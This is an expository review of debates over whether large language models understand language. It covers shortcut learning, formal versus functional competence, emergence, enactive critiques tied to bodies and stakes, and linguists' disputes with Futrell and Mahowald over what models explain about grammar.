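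Their main example is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each question gives an argument and two statements, and the system has to pick the statement that is consistent with the argument. In one question, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. One statement is that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other is that it is not. The first is correct, because the argument makes sense only if stealing a car is a felony. To see this, a reader has to connect the car thief with the felons.

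BERT came close to human performance on this task. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which statement was correct. A system that had learned these patterns could do better than chance without relating the statements to the argument. When the researchers altered the questions so that such words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of random guessing.

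BERT had learned a shortcut, a statistical cue that lets a system pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Shortcuts also occur outside language. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions.

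The BERT result is strong evidence about BERT on that task, because removing the cue removed nearly all of the apparent ability. It is much weaker evidence about larger models. Mitchell and Krakauer infer that many subtler shortcuts probably remain undetected, and that any test may contain correlations complex enough for a very large model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They may be right, but no test score could refute this. The suspicion is useful only if it leads to a specific cue that an experimenter can remove, as it did with BERT.

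### Tests made for people

Mitchell and Krakauer note that many psychological tests are thought to be reliable proxies for more general abilities in people, but that this may not hold for AI systems. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually do a good deal that the exam does not cover. The exam also relies on unstated assumptions about human candidates, for example that they have not memorised thousands of books and large parts of the internet. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Memorisation probably helped it with the earlier problems.

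In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell recommends testing AI with the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who cannot explain how they reached an answer. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Researchers used a similar control on an AI system that seemed to reason well about scientific diagrams. The system could still answer the questions without the diagrams, because the wording was enough to predict the answers.

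Melanie Mitchell also uses an old distinction between performance, what someone does on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. A student can do well on a test by memorising the solution, or do badly because they freeze. Similarly, a model's score on a test designed for people can understate or overstate its competence, so researchers need controls to interpret failures as well as successes.

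### Formal and functional competence

Mitchell and Krakauer credit language models with extraordinary formal competence, but hold that the models lack the conceptual understanding needed for humanlike functional competence. They take the terms "formal competence" and "functional competence" from Mahowald and colleagues.

Mahowald and colleagues base this distinction on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, responds reliably when people listen to, read or produce sentences. Brain scans show that it does not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Other networks handle these tasks, even when they are presented in words.

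Patients provide further evidence. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all ability to speak and understand speech, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations. Semantic dementia has almost the opposite effect. Patients can still speak but struggle with general knowledge, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures instead of words.

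Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to argue against inferring that a system thinks well because it is fluent, or that it is a bad model of language because it reasons badly. Both mistakes are common, the second among critics. Mitchell and Krakauer are concerned mainly with the first. Mahowald and colleagues give equal weight to the second, pointing out that the brain's language areas cannot do mathematics either.

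Formal competence also covers more than Bender and Koller's notion of form. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, because the brain's language network processes them, and they count general world knowledge as functional. A model with formal competence in this sense therefore has some command of meaning.

Mitchell and Krakauer attribute weak functional competence to missing concepts, whereas Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a system needs separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, which engineers could build in or which might form during training. Mahowald and colleagues also say that models that learn from language may be able to achieve functional competence, since text contains so much human knowledge. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of their co-authors, still stresses the difference between language and reasoning, writing in *Language Is Not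 All You Need* (2026) that "there is far more to intelligence than language".

Some of their evidence about models is out of date. Mahowald and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did badly at arithmetic with large numbers, but AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This progress fits their expectation that reasoning would take more than word prediction, because developers now train models specifically to reason, but it does not show that separate mechanisms have formed.

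Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that it is hard to look for the same division in a language model by questioning it. A researcher can ask a person with aphasia to compose music, but has to put every question to a text model in words. If the model answers wrongly, the cause may be how it processed the sentence or how it reasoned. Evidence about the human brain does not settle this, because a machine need not divide the work as a brain does.

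### Three questions about understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate over understanding in large language models to three questions. The first is whether it is a category error to say that these models understand, since they associate words with other words, while people associate words with experience. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never felt a tickle. The second is whether models might still form something like human concepts, and form better ones as they grow. The third is whether huge systems of correlations could do what concepts do, or even do things that people cannot.

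These questions call for different kinds of evidence. No benchmark could show that talk of understanding is a category error, since that is a claim about what "understanding" means. The tickle example also covers only part of the vocabulary, because words such as "seven" and "unless" do not name sensations. Researchers have to study the inside of the network to find out whether a model has concepts, but they can test whether correlations can replace concepts by varying the conditions and seeing whether performance holds up.

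Mitchell and Krakauer wonder whether correlations that held up everywhere should still be called "spurious", or the solutions that use them "shortcuts". Relying on the ruler in the skin photographs is a shortcut because it fails when doctors photograph lesions differently, but relying on a pattern that never failed would be hard to distinguish from knowledge.

The paper ends by proposing that AI research may have created new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". On this view, statistical models would do best where recorded knowledge is plentiful and performance matters most, while human intelligence would do best where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong. Mitchell and Krakauer cite DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which seem to bring an "alien" intuition to chess and protein structure. Citing the paper simply for the claim that language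 models do not understand is therefore inaccurate.

Krakauer's own answer, given to Nautilus a few days after publication, was "Yes and no". He agreed that language models understand in the sense of coordinating, as when one person asks for a spoon and another passes it. He thought GPT-4 probably lacked a more demanding kind of understanding, which lets someone learn calculus and then apply it to a problem the teacher never mentioned. The calculus example is no longer a good test for current systems, because AI has now solved mathematical problems that no teacher could have shown it how to solve.

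### Capability and intelligence

The two returned to the subject with John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) examines the claim that abilities "emerge" in language models as they grow. AI researchers often use the word to mean that a score rises suddenly. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

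In complexity science, emergence means that a system becomes organised so that a much shorter description still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without following each molecule. A jump in a network's test score does not show that anything like this has happened inside it. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of simplified internal variables that the network uses to produce its answers. They discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. They consider it a possible but uncertain case of emergence, because another study described this internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the model produces the network's moves.

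Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing more with less, and call it "an unproven feature of LLMs". Even real emergent capabilities would not amount to intelligence by this definition. A calculator has many capabilities, but it cannot draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, use a single idea, the inverse square law, for gravity, electrostatics, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues expect language models to surpass people at many tasks, as calculators did long ago, so high scores alone would not change their minds.

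They also cite research in which monkeys and people learned pairings of arbitrary symbols. After laborious training, neurons in the hippocampus came to represent the hidden rule behind the pairings. People who had the rule explained to them formed the same representation within minutes. According to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody has yet shown this kind of effect in a language model. But an instruction in a prompt also changes a model's behaviour at once, so the comparison depends on what the instruction does inside the network.

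Krakauer and colleagues include economy in their definition of intelligence, even counting the energy a solution takes. Others agree that language models lack this economy but still credit them with understanding. Downes (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarises a paper by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who find that models can form concepts, represent the state of the world, and grasp principles that unify many facts. The models do this with many mechanisms running in parallel, rather than with the single overriding principle that humans prefer. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, the remaining disagreement is about whether understanding has to be economical, and more experiments on models may not resolve it.

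A recent result in mathematics further challenges the comparison with calculators. An AI system solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Using an idea from one field in another is close to what the 2025 paper calls intelligence. In Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell called such a combination creative. But the case also reminded her of EURISKO, an early discovery program that produced hundreds of combinations of ideas and left people to pick out the few good ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system explored and how it recognised the right one.

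By 2026 Melanie Mitchell was making a more modest claim than the one about missing concepts. In The Yale Review she calls AI's abilities "jagged", because systems that do advanced mathematics can get easy questions wrong, and concludes that whatever internal models they have "are not like ours". The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that they have no internal models. She also told Quanta Magazine that there may be no single notion of real understanding. A system that writes a coherent story but cannot answer questions about it understands along one dimension and not another. Deep understanding might mean doing well along many dimensions.

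### Understanding as a useful description

Some of the disagreement comes from different accounts of what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish accounts based on ability, which a machine can satisfy by behaving in the right way, from accounts based on internal models. Mitchell and Krakauer's account is of the second kind.

By contrast, van Dijk and colleagues start from behaviour. They argue that nobody can observe understanding directly, even in other people. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, an onlooker assumes she wants to catch the bus and can predict that she will wave to the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. People attribute beliefs and desires because doing so helps them predict behaviour without knowing anything about the brain. Van Dijk and colleagues think the same reason can justify attributing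 understanding to a language model. The attribution lets users phrase requests briefly, explain errors ("the system confuses X with Y") and judge how far to rely on an answer. They accept that scientists may have stricter requirements, for example that such descriptions fit what is known about mental states in brains.

Mitchell and Krakauer say what they mean by understanding, so they largely avoid van Dijk and colleagues' complaint that critics who deny models "real" understanding rarely say what it is. Brittle errors still matter on the practical view. A user who credits a model with humanlike understanding will expect it to give the same answer when a question is reworded. If it doesn't, the attribution fails by the practical standard because it led to a wrong prediction.

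### All or nothing

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, accuse many critics of two mistakes. One is inferring from a simple training task that the processing must be simple too, which is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution also selects for something simple, survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

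The other mistake is to treat cognition as something a system either has at a human level or lacks altogether. One of their examples is a study that concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that reasoning models do not think. The other is Tomer Ullman's study of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label would deceive the person. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the question spelled out what a transparent bag lets someone see. The errors came partly from how the model handled transparent bags, so the original failure did not show that it could not represent beliefs.

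Keller and Eisenmann do not direct this charge at Mitchell and Krakauer, whose definition of understanding they report without objection. It would not fit the 2023 paper well, which grants the models sparks of humanlike ability and proposes several modes of understanding. The 2025 paper is more open to the charge because it draws a sharp line between capability and intelligence. However, treating cognition as a matter of degree doesn't make a score like BERT's valid evidence of an ability. If a cue accounts for nearly all of the score, the test has not measured even a small amount of the ability.

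Both sides draw on the same line of research at Anthropic, which traces how a model's internal features lead to its output. Keller and Eisenmann cite a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Tracing showed internal steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so the model had not just retrieved a stored answer. Krakauer and colleagues cite the finding that the mechanisms behind even simple responses are massively complex. The two findings are compatible. In the Dallas case, the model combined two facts in the right order, which takes more than relying on a cue word like "not". But the case does not show the kind of compact causal model that Mitchell and Krakauer have in mind.

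## Language as the activity of living, social speakers

Developers could respond to Bender and Koller's argument about training data by adding pictures to the data, and to Mitchell and Krakauer's argument about concepts by building networks with better models of cause and effect. Other critics think no such improvement would be enough. They hold that people can speak because they are living beings who depend on one another and can come to harm, and that a language model would not be such a being even if its training data were perfect.

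In *Large Models of What?* (2024), the AI researcher Abeba Birhane and the psychologist Marek McGann draw on the enactive approach to cognitive science to argue that language is an activity of living, social speakers. Enactive theories treat thinking and speaking as things a living being does to sustain itself in its surroundings, not as information processing that could run equally well on a computer.

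### Speaking as joint action

An enactive account starts with the living body, which constantly breaks down and has to act to hold itself together, for instance by finding food. Enactive researchers call this condition precariousness. Acting relieves one pressure but creates another, since looking for food uses energy. Birhane and McGann find the same pattern in skilled movement and in dealings with other people. The bodily, skilled and social levels also affect one another. For example, hunger shapes a society's mealtimes, which in turn affect when people feel hungry.

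Language helps people manage the pressures of doing things together. Two strangers at a job interview are coordinating before either speaks, because both know roughly how interviews go. Each remark has to suit the last question, the tone of the meeting and the applicant's wish for a job. A remark is incomplete until someone responds to it, and it usually settles one matter while raising another. Enactive writers call this activity "languaging", and they include in it gestures, pauses and what people leave unsaid.

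Birhane and McGann reject the assumptions that a language is a complete, stable thing and that a dataset could contain everything essential about it, which they think lie behind bold claims about language models. They compare language to a river. Water taken from a river is no longer the river, however much of it there is. Likewise, a corpus preserves the words of a conversation but not the activity in which people used them.

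A written record of language differs from the language itself. That leaves open how much a learner can get from the record, as Julian Michael pointed out in his reply to Bender and Koller. Scholars read Latin well, although its native speakers died long ago and left only writing. But these scholars can draw on their experience of human life and their knowledge of another language, and a text-only model cannot.

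Conversation also needs constant repair. People hesitate, misspeak and choose the wrong word, and their listeners help them out. Birhane and McGann cite a finding by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification roughly once every 84 seconds. Asking "Which table?" at the right moment takes some sense of where the conversation is heading and what has gone wrong. Birhane and McGann think that understanding a language means taking part in this joint work. They also think language in its simplest form looks more like an adult's exchanges with a baby who cannot yet talk than like a grammatical sentence on a screen.

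They compare chatting with a model to playing a video game that generates new landscape whenever the player nears the edge, but whose objects blur when the player walks up to them. Similarly, they argue, a model can always produce more text, but the text becomes vague or false when a user asks for more detail. If an answer is true, it matches the world only by coincidence, as a game's landscape might happen to resemble a real one. They conclude that people cannot use language models to understand or navigate the real world.

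That conclusion is wrong for present systems. A system that searches the web or runs code it has written receives results from outside the conversation and can correct itself. Even text-only models answered far too many questions about capital cities and chemistry correctly for it to be coincidence.

### Bodies and the case of Helen Keller

Birhane and McGann think bodies matter even when people only exchange text. When people read a story, they draw on their emotions, their feeling for rhythm and their experience of sharing attention with others. When words aren't enough, two people can use shared experiences to work out what they mean. A person and a language model have no such experiences in common.

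A familiar objection is based on the case of Helen Keller, an American writer born in 1880, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. When Keller was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. Keller later graduated from college and wrote several books. If she could master English without the two senses most people use to learn a language, perhaps a machine that receives only symbols could master it too.

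Helen Keller's success refutes the claim that language requires sight or hearing, but it fits the enactive claim that language requires a body and other people. She had seen and heard for more than a year as a small child, and she was already using signs of her own before her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller describes how she grasped that things have names when Sullivan held one of her hands under a stream of water and spelled "water" into the other. Keller received the word together with the sensation, from a person who was attending to the same thing. She could also touch, taste, smell, move about and quarrel with Sullivan.

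Keller's case does count against stricter theories that require a matching experience for every word. She wrote about colours and sounds, and some critics accused her of using words she could not understand. Her readers followed her without difficulty, and she must have learned much of this vocabulary through other words. But she had some contact with the world to build on, like the octopus in Michael's story about colour words. Her case is therefore better evidence that a learner can learn language with limited contact with the world than with none.

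### Stakes and promises

Birhane and McGann argue that human speakers always have something to lose. They call people's exposure to injury, exploitation or injustice through their social lives "precarity". Even small talk in a waiting room carries some risk to a person's standing. A model has no body to keep alive and feels no guilt or satisfaction about its output. The values that shape the exchange are those of the users, the developers and the companies that own the system.

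The philosopher John Haugeland had made a similar point when he remarked that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains his reasoning. Some of what people say makes sense only in terms of guilt, shame or embarrassment, which affect a person's sense of self. Someone translating a story about an embarrassing incident, for example, has to understand why it was embarrassing. Haugeland inferred that only someone with a vulnerable self could understand such things.

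Haugeland's claim is about comprehension, so evidence can count for or against it. Current assistants translate well. A defender of the claim would need to show that these systems do clearly worse on passages whose meaning depends on shame or embarrassment, or deny, as Bender and Koller were willing to do, that accurate translation requires understanding.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus connected intelligence with involvement in a world. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) is a revision of his 1972 critique of AI. Its chapter "The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior" raises the possibility that detached, logical thinking derives from "involved" abilities, some of which people share with animals. Dreyfus found it ironic that computers handled logic and artificial languages brilliantly but struggled to recognise patterns and use ordinary language.

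Dreyfus argued largely against programs that followed explicit rules, and the success of neural networks, which learn from examples, supports that part of his critique. But most of these networks have no body, so their success also weakens the case that fluent language requires one.

A promise shows what words gain when people have something at stake. Suppose a friend tells a hospital patient, "I'll pick you up at noon." The patient stops looking for a taxi. If the friend is unsure which entrance to use, the friend asks. If the friend doesn't turn up, the patient is entitled to an explanation, and a poor one may damage the friendship. Both know this, which is partly why the promise reassures the patient.

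A text-only model can generate the same sentence. A patient who didn't know where it came from would understand it the same way, but no car would arrive. If the patient complained, the model would generate an apology, but apologizing would have no consequences for the model.

Now suppose developers connect the model to a calendar and a taxi service. The system books a car, checks the traffic and sends a message when the driver is late. The sentence is now a reliable guide to what will happen, which is much of what the patient wanted from the promise. Yet if no car comes, the patient will seek a refund from the company, because the system has no money or friendships to lose. Assertions, like promises, commit the speaker. Someone who says the last train leaves at eleven vouches for it, and a stranded listener can fairly ask how they knew.

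Being answerable in this way may matter for responsibility, or for a system's moral standing, without being necessary for competence in a language. A con artist who promises to repay a loan without intending to still uses the language well. A judge can understand a contract without being a party to it. Enactive theorists can reply that con artists and judges have plenty at stake elsewhere in their lives, and learned what promises are by making and breaking some. This reply is hard to test on people, because every human speaker has such stakes and experience.

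Language models make it possible to test whether understanding promises requires having stakes of one's own. A model has never owed anyone anything. If it can still tell a promise from a prediction, and work out who may complain when someone breaks a promise, then that knowledge does not require such stakes. The model would still not be bound by its words, but it would understand what binds other speakers, at least by the standards we apply to a judge.

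### Predictions and definitions

Birhane and McGann's most vivid evidence is "algospeak", the substitute vocabulary people invent to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+". These substitutes work because people urgently want to discuss these subjects and because others in the community can guess what the new words mean.

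Birhane and McGann accept that a model might swap words if suitably prompted, but doubt that it would do so unprompted to keep a conversation going. They add that if models felt any such pressure, they would probably already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. These are predictions about behaviour, but other parts of the argument are closer to definitions, as the last row of the table shows.

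| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models seldom ask for clarification | Frequent questions at points where a person would also ask |
| Models cannot effectively invent words | New words that other speakers understand and adopt |
| Models do not look for another way to express something that a filter blocks | Unprompted rewording in order to continue a conversation |
| Models lack agency because agency is "definitional of living systems" | Nothing that a non-living system could do |

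The predictions concern systems from 2023 and 2024. For example, Birhane and McGann use a ChatGPT exchange from April 2023 to illustrate their claim that models lose track of a conversation. Whether the predictions succeed or fail would not settle why a model behaves as it does. Models might ask few clarifying questions because they have no stake in the conversation, but training might also be the cause. People who rate single replies may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and developers could change what they reward. To support the enactive explanation, researchers would have to find shortcomings that persist after such changes.

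The definition in the last row is a legitimate choice of terms. It marks a real difference between organisms and today's machines, but it can't be used to predict what a machine will be unable to say. Birhane and McGann do not rely on it consistently, since they accept that engineers may one day build artificial linguistic agents. They insist only that fluent text could never be the evidence for this, and that the evidence would have to come from embodied interaction in which something matters to the participants.

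### Text as a small part of language

Language models have learned mainly from writing, and one can object to this without accepting anything enactive theorists say about life and stakes. In *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* (2024), Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty argue that writing is a technology, and sometimes a poor record of what people do when they talk. People spoke or signed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote. Of the 7,168 living languages that the catalogue Ethnologue listed in 2023, only 4,178 had a writing system. BLOOM, the most multilingual model that Cuskley and colleagues mention, covered 46. No sign language has a widely used written form, so a text-only model misses an entire kind of human language.

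Text leaves out much of a spoken conversation, including gestures, intonation and the timing of turns. In writing, "Do you like coffee or tea?" could be a yes-or-no question or a request to choose between the drinks, and a speaker's intonation usually shows which. Writing sometimes adds information that speech lacks, as when spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son". Readers and listeners therefore solve somewhat different problems.

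Cuskley and colleagues conclude that the performance of language models cannot settle how children learn language or how the ability evolved. They compare studying models for this purpose to studying a hot air balloon to learn how animals fly. The analogy assumes that models and people produce language by different mechanisms, which is part of what is in dispute. A balloon floats because it is lighter than the surrounding air, so studying one reveals little about wings. An aeroplane is also a human invention, but it relies on lift, as a bird does. Researchers have to look inside language models to find out whether they share any comparable mechanism with people.

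Children hear far fewer words than a model is trained on, but they also get sights, sounds and social exchanges. In the same paper, Cuskley and colleagues suggest that all this experience might contain as much information as a model's training text, although nobody has measured it well enough to say. This possibility complicates comparisons between children and models.

In their 2026 reply to commentaries on their work, Futrell and Mahowald accept many of these criticisms but object to treating today's limits as permanent, a mistake they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". They think researchers can extend the work on written English to dialects, audio, sign languages and mixtures of languages. They add that web text is richer than critics suppose, because it includes informal messages in which emoji and other cues partly substitute for tone and gesture.

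Speech seems the most promising of these extensions. Cuskley and colleagues doubted that developers could build models for unwritten languages, because speech recognition systems learned from recordings paired with written transcripts. But some newer networks learn from recordings alone. In experiments, these networks have distinguished vowels and consonants, words and even tones, often after less than 1,000 hours of speech. The results show that a network can discover some structure in speech without writing, though not that it can hold a conversation in an unwritten language. Futrell and Mahowald welcome a proposal by Marianne de Heer Kloots and colleagues that linguists study such models.

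Language models can get grammar wrong even in languages with plenty of text. *Linguistics Should Not Stop Worrying About Languages Other Than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson) describes a test of certain Icelandic phrases in which an adjective must match the gender of the noun after it. Models often matched it to the subject before it instead. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and only 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance.

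The scores come from the leading models of 2024 and may no longer hold, but they are still informative because the rule has no known exceptions and a child masters it after hearing perhaps 20 million words. The largest online collection of Icelandic has about 2.6 billion words, so a lack of text does not obviously explain the models' errors. Ármannsson and colleagues reasonably warn against drawing conclusions about human language from success in English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that children learn all languages on roughly similar timescales, so it would be very surprising if neural networks could learn English but not, even in principle, a language of a different type. Neither the test nor the reply gives any reason to think that having a body would have helped the models with the adjectives.

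### Language use and systems with goals

The argument about communication comes closer to the enactive view. Futrell and Mahowald see the success of language models as support for usage-based linguistics, which holds that people build grammar from patterns in the language they encounter. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues object that the models find patterns but don't take part in the interaction that usage-based linguists consider essential.

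A 2019 study of children learning Finnish and Polish shows how having something to say can affect learning. The children heard verb forms for "you" very often, yet they produced the forms for "I" earlier and more accurately. A computer model that learned from similar input produced the "you" forms first because they were more frequent. This difference apparently arises because children talk about themselves to get things they want, while the model only tracks frequencies.

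Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues emphasise a different effect of communication. In their field, researchers ask people to learn a miniature language and reproduce it for the next learner, who does the same. After several rounds, the language becomes easy to learn but useless for conveying anything. If participants also have to use the language to communicate, it keeps a useful structure. Text also deteriorates when it passes from one language model to the next.

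These experiments help explain why languages are structured as they are, but they do not show that a newcomer has to communicate to learn a language that already has this structure. A model trained on human writing benefits from the communicating that the writers and their ancestors did.

Futrell and Mahowald agree that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together. They expect the problem to shrink as developers train models through human feedback, tasks and exchanges with other models. An AI agent that helps someone write a program has a goal, may need to find out what the person wants, and can discover that the program doesn't work. In small-scale experiments, training models to communicate successfully has mostly lowered their scores on grammar tests. But such training doesn't have to make models less fluent. The leading assistants remain fluent even though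 their developers reward them for helpful replies and completed tasks.

An enactive theorist can answer that developers and users give the agent its goals, and that it does not have to reach them to survive. On this view, the system has nothing to lose if the hospital patient is left waiting, though this may not affect whether it asks about the right entrance before it books the car.

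## The dispute among linguists over whether language models explain anything about language

Linguists want to explain how people learn and use language, and why human languages have the forms they do. They disagree about whether language models help with this. A machine can write well without helping to explain any of it, so the dispute would continue even if everyone agreed that the models understand what they write.

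The fullest record of the dispute is an exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, made up of Futrell and Mahowald's article, 25 commentaries by other researchers and the pair's 2026 response. The article begins with an imagined lunch in 1968 between Norm, who develops theories of grammar, and his friend Claudette, who wants to build a machine that talks. Both expect Norm's theories to be useful for the machine. By 2025 Claudette has the machine, but its design seems to have nothing to do with his theories. Futrell and Mahowald conclude neither that Norm was wrong nor that the machine is irrelevant. Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski distrust this middle position and suggest in their commentary that it threatens theories like Norm's.

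### Chomsky's argument from 1957

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris developed procedures for discovering the structure of a language from the statistics of texts. One of them located the boundaries between parts of words by measuring how predictable each next element was. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that such statistics could not characterise grammar, using the strings "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would reject both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English".

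A model that only counts can fail to distinguish the grammatical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the ungrammatical "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." A simple Markov model, for example, estimates the probability of each word from the word before it. If "colorless green" and "ideas green" never occur in its data, it gives both pairs, and therefore both strings, a probability of zero.

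It is not true of a model that groups words into classes according to the contexts they share. Such a model can estimate the probability of "ideas" after "green" in two steps:

P(ideas | green) = P(noun | adjective) × P(ideas | noun)

The two strings contain the same five words, so factors such as P(ideas | noun) occur in both probabilities and cancel when we compare them. The comparison depends only on the order of the classes. English has many sequences of adjective, adjective, noun, verb and adverb, and very few in the reverse order, so the model assigns a higher probability to Chomsky's first string, even though no part of it appeared in the training data. Neural language models have no fixed list of classes, but they also generalise across words that occur in similar contexts.

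Chomsky's broader point, that "grammatical" does not mean "probable", still holds. Futrell and Mahowald accept it, and their example "Snails died the old" shows that an ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one. But Chomsky's 1957 argument does not show that a statistical learner cannot acquire a grammar.

Later generative linguists predicted limits on how much grammar statistical models could learn. In 2011, Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent neural networks, an older design, could ever be much more powerful than models that look only at pairs of words. In 2015, Martin Everaert and colleagues compared "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" with the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" They thought a statistical system could not tell the two apart unless someone built certain formal structures into it. Neural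 networks have since learned far more grammar than these linguists predicted, though linguists still disagree about how much.

### Language as a system inside the mind

Generative linguistics, the school that grew from Chomsky's work, explains grammar as a mental system that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, without limit. The resulting structure is hierarchical. For example, "The linguist saw the alien with a telescope" has two meanings, because "with a telescope" can belong either to "the alien" or to "saw the alien". Both meanings have the same words in the same order, so they must differ in a structure that the word sequence does not show.

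Generative linguists also want to explain how children settle on a grammar. Any set of example sentences fits many possible rules, just as many different curves can pass through the same points on a graph. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, something beyond the data that makes it favour some rules over others. Chomsky proposed that children are born with a Universal Grammar, which rules out most possible grammars in advance. This would explain both how children learn from limited evidence and why human languages have so much in common. On this view, a good theory of grammar allows every language that people could acquire and no others. By that standard, a general-purpose network looks unpromising from the start, because it also allows languages that people could not acquire.

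*Large language models are not about natural language*, by Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues, gives the harshest verdict in the exchange, calling language models "useless for linguistics". Bolhuis and his colleagues hold that meaning is determined by hierarchical structures in the mind, some of which are never expressed, and that language models do not form such structures. They also see nothing new in analyzing strings statistically, since in 1913 Andrei Markov published a statistical analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

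Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast language models with children. They write that children can build grammatical structures without hearing relevant examples, and at some stages use structures that the adults around them don't. They also cite data centres' energy use. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists often train small models of their own, and estimate that training one at home takes about 36 cents' worth of electricity, roughly as much as baking a cake. The facts about children matter more, but Futrell and Mahowald do not deny that models learn differently from children. Bolhuis and colleagues' conclusion depends mainly on the claim that a probabilistic model of strings cannot contain the structures that matter.

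### The epicycles objection

Even if a network did capture those structures, its success might explain nothing. Ptolemy's astronomy described the paths of planets using epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can approximate any path, including paths that no planet follows, so we can't learn from a good fit why the planets move as they do. If a neural network can similarly learn any pattern, we can't learn anything about English from its success with the language.

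Futrell and Mahowald find versions of this objection in the work of Chomsky, Andrea Moro and others. They also attribute the claim that networks "could learn to approximate anything" to a one-page paper by Rawski and Baumont. Heinz and Rawski reply that the paper contains no such claim. The objection is serious whoever holds it, because without it researchers could mistake a flexible learner for a theory.

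A network may be able to represent a rule yet rarely learn it. One example is the rule for telling whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, where changing any single digit changes the answer. A transformer can represent this rule, but only with weights so sensitive that a small change to them produces a different rule. Training proceeds by small changes, so it seldom reaches such a setting.

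Human languages mostly avoid rules of this kind too. Linguists know of no language in which a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of some sound. English does have a rule like this for repeated negation, but people struggle to apply it. Listeners who hear that somebody is "not not not not not not wearing a tie" have to count before they know that the person is wearing one. Futrell and Mahowald see the avoidance of such rules as a bias that networks share with human language, although no engineer put it there for that purpose. Ptolemy's system of circles had no comparable bias toward the paths that planets follow.

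Futrell and Mahowald also base an argument about how children learn language on a surprise in machine learning. Statisticians used to expect a very flexible learner to memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. As researchers made models more flexible, errors on new examples did fall and then rise. But in the late 2010s, researchers found that errors fell again in even more flexible models, a pattern called double descent. Very large networks could memorise all their examples, yet they tend to find simple solutions that also work for new ones. Futrell and Mahowald infer that a child doesn't need a short list of permitted grammars to learn a language. On this view, an innate Universal Grammar remains possible, but linguists can no longer argue that learning would be impossible without one.

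Heinz and Rawski object that these "soft" preferences rest on hard limits that the argument leaves out, such as the fixed set of functions a given network can compute. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every learner has limits in that sense. The statisticians were surprised by how little those limits explained about which solution a large network finds.

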